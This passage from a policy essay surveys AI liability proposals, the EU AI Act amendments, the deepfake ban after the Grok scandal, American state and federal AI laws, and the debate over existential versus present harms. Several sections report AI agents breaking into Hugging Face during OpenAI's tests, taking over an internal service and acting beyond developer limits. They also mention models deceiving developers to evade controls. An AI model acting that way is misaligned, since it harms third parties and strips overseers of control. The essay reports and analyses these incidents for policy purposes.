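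Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, according to a Politico report relayed by Stanciuc. To the proposal's credit, OpenAI would be one of the first companies it covered, but it would leave out boiler software, hiring tools and companion apps. It is also a change of direction for OpenAI, which in April 2026 backed a state bill that would limit liability for catastrophic harm (Love, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*).

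The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, now offers states a model bill. According to its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), frontier models would count as products, and it would never be a defence that a model "acted on its own". The bill would also void contracts that move a frontier developer's liability onto its customers, which would rule out the indemnity clause in the warehouse example.

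The *Stochastic Parrots* team defended nearly the same conclusion against the institute three years earlier, but the two sides still disagree about premise 1. The model bill covers only general-purpose systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and could cause death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. It exempts narrow tools, which would include a biased credit-scoring model.

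### Objections to liability

#### It will deter innovation

The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. At the September hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans worried about falling behind China. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House. Trump called them "morally binding", but nobody can collect damages for the breach of a moral commitment.

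How serious the objection is depends on the rule. A negligence standard requires only precautions that are worth more than they cost, so a company that takes them is unlikely to be held liable unless a court makes a mistake. Strict liability can drive a product off the market, as it did with the boiler system that earned $250,000 and cost $300,000 in sensors and fires. That is a good result if $250,000 is the system's full value. But if the system also saves tenants $200,000 on heating, and the company can't charge for those savings, society loses a useful product.

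Open models have this problem more than most, because their makers give them away and collect little of the benefit. Kahn says one drawback of strict liability is that it might reduce open-source AI development. Another is that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. A developer liable for a law firm's misuse of its model might prefer to sell legal advice itself so it can control how people use the model.

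The point about China is weaker than it sounds, because a Chinese company that sells to Americans would face the same liability. The AI LEAD Act would also make foreign developers appoint an American representative who can receive lawsuits. American companies would be at a disadvantage mainly in countries with laxer rules, and only if American law still applied to them there. Neither side offers much evidence about how large these effects would be.

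#### Some losses are too big to insure

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets, and a flaw in its model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million a year. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year. It is in the same position as the small boiler company, and no ordinary insurer could cover the remaining $990 billion.

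In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned jointly by the frontier companies. Each company would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. American nuclear operators already share such a fund, and in return Congress capped their liability. The risk is that the companies, as competitors, will agree on standards that suit them all. Even a well-run fund would be far smaller than $1 trillion.

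The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has a different solution. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should use *punitive damages*, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could have been catastrophes. Suppose the developer's flaw also has a 2 percent chance each year of causing an ordinary $20 million accident. Liability already makes the developer count $100,000 of the $10 million in expected catastrophic loss, so $9.9 million is missing. A court can supply it by adding

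$9,900,000 / 0.02 = $495 million

to the damages for each small accident. The developer then has a reason to worry about the whole risk while it is still around to pay.

The arithmetic works, but using it in court would require changes to the law and better evidence. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they would have to relax that requirement to adopt Weil's proposal. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are almost 25 times the loss. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too high. Finally, the method works only if a flaw causes small accidents before the large one, because otherwise there is no case in which to award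 the damages.

Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would help with smaller companies. The boiler company, for example, could pay neither $495 million nor $1 trillion.

#### Victims can't prove causation

In the autoplay example, the feature causes only 3 of every 13 cases of depression, so on the statistics alone all 13 teenagers lose.

The European presumptions help when the evidence exists and the company has it. They probably wouldn't help these teenagers, who would still have to show that causation was likely. Courts could instead make the company pay each of the 13 teenagers 3/13 of her loss. It would then pay for three cases in total, the number it caused. Because nobody can tell which three those are, ten teenagers would receive money for depression that autoplay didn't cause, and the other three would receive too little.

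California's Supreme Court took a step in this direction in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which concerned a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it. The daughters couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed them to collect from each company in proportion to its share of the market. In that case, though, the drug had clearly caused the injuries. Most courts still refuse to award a share of the loss merely because a product raised the risk.

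#### Payment comes after the harm

Compensation is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm cannot be undone. Sewell Setzer died almost two years before his mother's case settled.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm if it expects to pay for it. The boiler company fits an overheating sensor to avoid liability for future fires. But this depends on the company having enough money to pay, on victims being able to prove their claims, and on managers taking a 2 percent risk seriously when this year's budget is tight. If any of these conditions fails, the company may not fit the sensor despite the threat of a lawsuit. A safety inspector could require the sensor before the boilers are switched on, but she would first need to know that overheating was a danger and that the sensor worked.

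## Regulation built on present harms, and what it can miss

Under premise 1 of the argument from present-day harm, a safety inspector would learn what to look for from documented harms. This works well for boilers, because the record of their explosions goes back two centuries. AI systems change faster than boilers, and new kinds of harm may not resemble those already documented.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

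A *use-based* rule applies to what an organisation does with an AI system. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants might have to explain its refusals, whichever model it uses. A *model-based* rule applies to the AI system itself, often before anyone has decided what to use it for. For example, a legislature might require developers of the most capable models to test whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon, and to report the results.

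Premise 1 supports use-based rules. Wrongful arrests, job rejections and stopped benefits all arose in particular uses of AI, and in several of those cases the deployer's decisions caused most of the harm. Nobody has documented a pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen, so the premise offers little direct support for testing for that risk.

A lawmaker who cares only about present harms may still want some duties on developers. If 10,000 firms use the same general-purpose model, a use-based rule makes each of them look for the same flaw, which the developer could fix once. But the developer can't know that one of those firms will use the model to choose whose welfare payments to stop.

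### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both kinds of rule. Its list of "high-risk" uses covers eight areas, including hiring, credit and welfare. The Act calls developers *providers*, and gives them and deployers separate duties. In the loan example, the main ones would be these:

| | Software firm (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data for bias, document the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements | Assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights |
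| During use | Supply instructions and make human oversight possible | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants about it |
| Afterwards | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Keep logs, report serious incidents and explain a decision to an applicant who asks |

If the bank substantially modifies the model, it takes on the provider's duties. The software firm must then normally tell the bank about the model's known limitations and failure modes.

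Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. Developers and deployers were due to start meeting the high-risk duties for listed uses on 2 August 2026, but now have until 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The preamble to the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies.

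*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, because the EU withdrew no rule that already applied and added two new bans. That is fair, but the postponed rules are the ones that best fit premise 1. A person rejected for a job by biased software in spring 2027 will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection law. Even after December 2027, a developer can keep selling a type of system already on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stays the same. This gives the maker of a biased hiring tool a reason not to redesign it.

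Another amendment should help victims of discrimination. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which can make it hard to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently. The amended Act lets developers and deployers of any AI system use such data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias, though most of them are still not required to check for it.

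### From Grok's images to a European ban

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on X. Within days, users were making realistic sexualised pictures of real women and girls without their consent. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that users made at least 6,700 of these pictures on 5 and 6 January alone. A European Commission spokesperson called the material "appalling" and "clearly illegal".

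Existing law dealt mainly with the people who made such pictures and the platforms that spread them. The AI Act did not forbid companies from offering tools that produced them. The Commission happened to have proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, as Cooley notes, so politicians could attach a ban to it. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* that governments added one at the last minute in March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill. Members of the European Parliament reached their own deal on a ban the same week. The ban took effect about eleven months after the scandal, on 2 December 2026 according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

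The wording closely follows premise 3. A company may not offer an AI system whose purpose is to make such images or child sexual abuse material. If this material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of a system, the company may offer the system only with reasonable and adequate safeguards, which could include refusal training and output filters. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system *for the purpose* of making the material. A photographer who retouches wedding pictures with a badly protected tool therefore does not break the ban, but the tool's developer does. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

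(The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph at home is a matter for criminal law.)

This is premise 1 at its best, because the harm was specific, the response was quick, and the duty fell on the company that could prevent it. But "nudifying" apps had existed since 2019, and Bender and Hanna listed deepfake pornography as a harm in 2023. The ban came only after a scandal on one of the world's largest platforms, because documentation alone was not enough. Victims of less conspicuous harms can't count on a similar scandal to prompt action.

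The ban also isn't purely use-based, because it regulates what a system can readily produce and how well its developer has protected it, regardless of what most customers use it for.

### The United States

#### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other necessities, but the law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining rules cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. They apply when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision.

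An applicant will find it easier to learn why a company refused her, but she will still have to prove discrimination under existing law. The act creates no new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The act also specifies how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), neither can shift its responsibility for such claims by contract, so a vendor could not use an indemnity clause like the one in the warehouse example.

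The start date is 1 January 2027, but enforcement is uncertain. In April, xAI, the company behind Grok, sued over the 2024 law, and Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended. The state's attorney general is still writing detailed rules. His office kept the January date in its October draft and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is not binding and asks for a grace period of at least twelve months.

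#### Federal attempts to override the states

Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the Trump administration proposed action against state AI laws in July 2026. The proposal singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", a use-based law that the state had already repealed.

A draft House bill from June could block state laws that regulate AI models. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes it as barring states for three years from laws "targeting the development of AI models", while requiring large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan are its sponsors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers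 of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). These drafts compete with dozens of other AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). No federal override appears to have become law by early December.

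#### California's SB 53 and government access to models

The House draft would put California's SB 53 at risk. This law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days.

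SB 53 shows that a model-based rule can also fail to cover the risks it is meant to address. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A computing threshold also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

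The federal government has gained access to new models without a statute. A June 2026 executive order set up a "voluntary framework" for companies to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials may be finding dangerous flaws, but outsiders can't check what they test for or whether they treat competitors alike. People who want policy based on documented evidence have good reason to object to this secrecy, even if they accept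 the testing.

### *AI as Normal Technology*

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for basing rules on evidence. In their 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they call AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control.

The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* starts with the pace of change. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its development into products and its spread through society. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, factory owners had to reorganise production before they benefited from electricity, and a lawyer's job involves much more than the bar exam that AI can pass. He cites a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working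 hours. If AI spreads this slowly through the work that matters most, regulators will have time to see harms and respond, as premise 1 requires.

The two also prefer *resilience* to *nonproliferation*. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, while nonproliferation means keeping powerful models in few hands. Narayanan argues that nonproliferation makes a shock more sudden when it comes. He adds that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power. The British rule that makes banks refund scam victims is a good example of resilience.

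They don't want governments to ignore catastrophic risks. In the essay they treat a takeover by uncontrolled AI as speculative, meaning nobody has the evidence to estimate its probability. They want policymakers to gather that evidence, through incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, before they impose costly restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since found some agreement with their opponents. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has AI overtaking humanity within a few years, agreed that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems, and that transparency and auditing are worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if AI that matched humans at everything arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology.

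Critics dispute the claim that slow institutions limit how fast AI spreads. Scott Alexander, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), replied that people start using AI at work long before their institutions approve it. Others add that institutions' slowness isn't evidence about AI itself, and that a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need anyone else to adopt the technology.

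In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. That prediction still holds, but it already looks fragile. In spring 2025, professional forecasters led bots by 20 points a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, Metaculus found a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots.

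The break-in at Hugging Face challenges the argument about time more directly. OpenAI's agents did the damage during the company's own test, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. For such harms, resilience helps only if the victim has good defences, and regulators can't rely on gradual spread for warning.

### What the record of past harm leaves out

#### Rules arrive late

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for hiring software will apply from December 2027. A harm that doubles every year would become about 100 times as common in that time. It would nearly double in the eleven months between the Grok scandal and the ban. A harm that stays constant, such as bias in a tool that employers use at a steady rate, does far less extra damage during the delay.

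Supporters of premise 1 can reply that a lack of evidence was not the main obstacle. Amazon had already abandoned its biased recruiting tool when the Commission wrote its proposal. Legislators can also take years over a model-based rule, and the companies that would have to obey it are larger and better at lobbying.

#### Some harms allow no second attempt

People can learn from a harm only if some of them survive it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that if a superintelligent AI does threaten human existence, humanity will probably get only one chance to respond correctly. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed such worries, argues that a large enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

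Suppose a testing programme costs $1 billion a year and might prevent an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 10 million people. At $10 million a life, that disaster would cost $100 trillion, so the programme pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability by 1 in 100,000. But nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that has never happened, so the same calculation could justify almost any precaution, including ones that do nothing. This is a good reason to share Narayanan and Kapoor's caution.

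A better solution is to recognize that evidence of danger doesn't have to come from past harm. Airlines report near misses, and regulators act on them without waiting for a crash. Similarly, a test in which a model helps untrained volunteers through a dangerous laboratory procedure is documented evidence, even if no one was harmed. Premise 1 is attractive mainly because it bases policy on facts rather than on someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a version that started from documented *hazards* would do the same. It would support requiring tests and incident reports for the most capable models, but not yet a ban on building them. Its weakness is that developers run many of the tests and choose what to publish, so it needs outside testers with a right of access.

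#### A rule for yesterday's case may not fit an agent

Colorado's law covers consequential decisions about consumers, and the EU drew up its list of high-risk uses with similar decisions in mind. An agent that breaks into another company's computers makes no decision about a consumer. The AI Act also mostly exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, and several of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests.

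Even so, the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, according to Stanciuc. The rules on general-purpose models probably give it a better basis for action than the rules on uses, and the companies may argue that the exemption protects them. If they win, Europe's main AI law will be of little use against one of the year's most conspicuous AI harms.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

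Bender and Hanna have called p(doom) a ruse, and the *Nature* editorial urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this complaint as an explicit argument. In their version, talk of existential risk increases investment and hype, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI, all of which distracts from real harms.

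They find little support for the distraction argument. The release of ChatGPT can explain both the surge in investment and the fear. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. A year later he signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, but it did not replace the deepfake laws. They concede that some distraction is possible, since there may be trade-offs between categories of risk.

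Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper's reasoning is sound but limited. It shows that attention to present harms has grown, but that attention might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that address that question directly. They ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no news items. Everyone then rated different risks. The table shows how the stories about a threat to humanity changed the average rating compared with the control group.

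| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

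Significance here is adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. The stories made people more worried about catastrophe and, in the first study, about immediate harm too. The −0.42 is the only result that favours the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. In that study, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

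This is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the claim. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a person can rate two risks highly without choosing between them, while a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

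The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The EU postponed its rules on hiring, credit and welfare but kept its systemic-risk rules for general-purpose models in place, which looks like the pattern Bender and Hanna feared. However, the stated reasons for the delay were missing standards and the burden on business, not extinction, and the same package banned nudifying tools. In Washington, lawmakers could agree to override state laws in exchange for a federal law on catastrophic risk. That would be a real trade-off, although companies that dislike state regulation would want to override it whether or not anyone feared extinction.

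Campaigners may have an incentive to focus on nearby harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue from surveys and message tests that the public responds more to harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health than to warnings of extinction.

### When a present harm is also a failure of control

This year's agent incidents concern both camps. They are documented harms with identifiable victims, so premise 1 covers them. They also began when AI systems acted outside the limits their developers had set, which is what the signatories of the extinction statement feared. A lawmaker with either concern could write the same rules on isolating tests, reporting incidents and deciding who must stop an agent.

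An opportunity to stop a dangerous AI is useful only if somebody has the duty and the authority to take it. At OpenAI, people noticed that agents had taken over an internal service, and then they resumed testing. The incidents also bear on an argument that Swoboda and colleagues call "checkpoints for intervention", which holds that humanity needn't fear a dangerous AI because it will have several opportunities to stop one. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made this argument in 2016 when he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse.

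Supporters of the argument from present-day harm can reply that this was an ordinary human failure, as premise 2 implies. That is true, but Swoboda and colleagues see a danger in stopping there. If every technological disaster can be traced back far enough to count as a human failure, then "fix the human failures" is empty advice. Working out which failures matter requires studying how agents escape, cooperate and deceive, which is much of what the other camp works on.

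*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms to society can also make other existential risks worse. A country whose citizens no longer trust any news, for example, may cope badly with a pandemic. Narayanan reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point, since he regards a free press and fair labour markets as the best defence against catastrophe.

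Specialists also don't divide cleanly into those worried about present harms and those worried about future ones. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to pick the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. All three are partly present harms and partly fears about the future.

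A break-in at a software company is weak evidence that AI will kill everyone, and people can still disagree about how much to spend on unprecedented disasters. Harms also still compete for attention, and two present harms can compete as easily as a present harm and a future one. Senators introduced a bill on hacking agents about ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, but the federal government has withdrawn its guidance on hiring software since Derek Mobley sued over such a tool.
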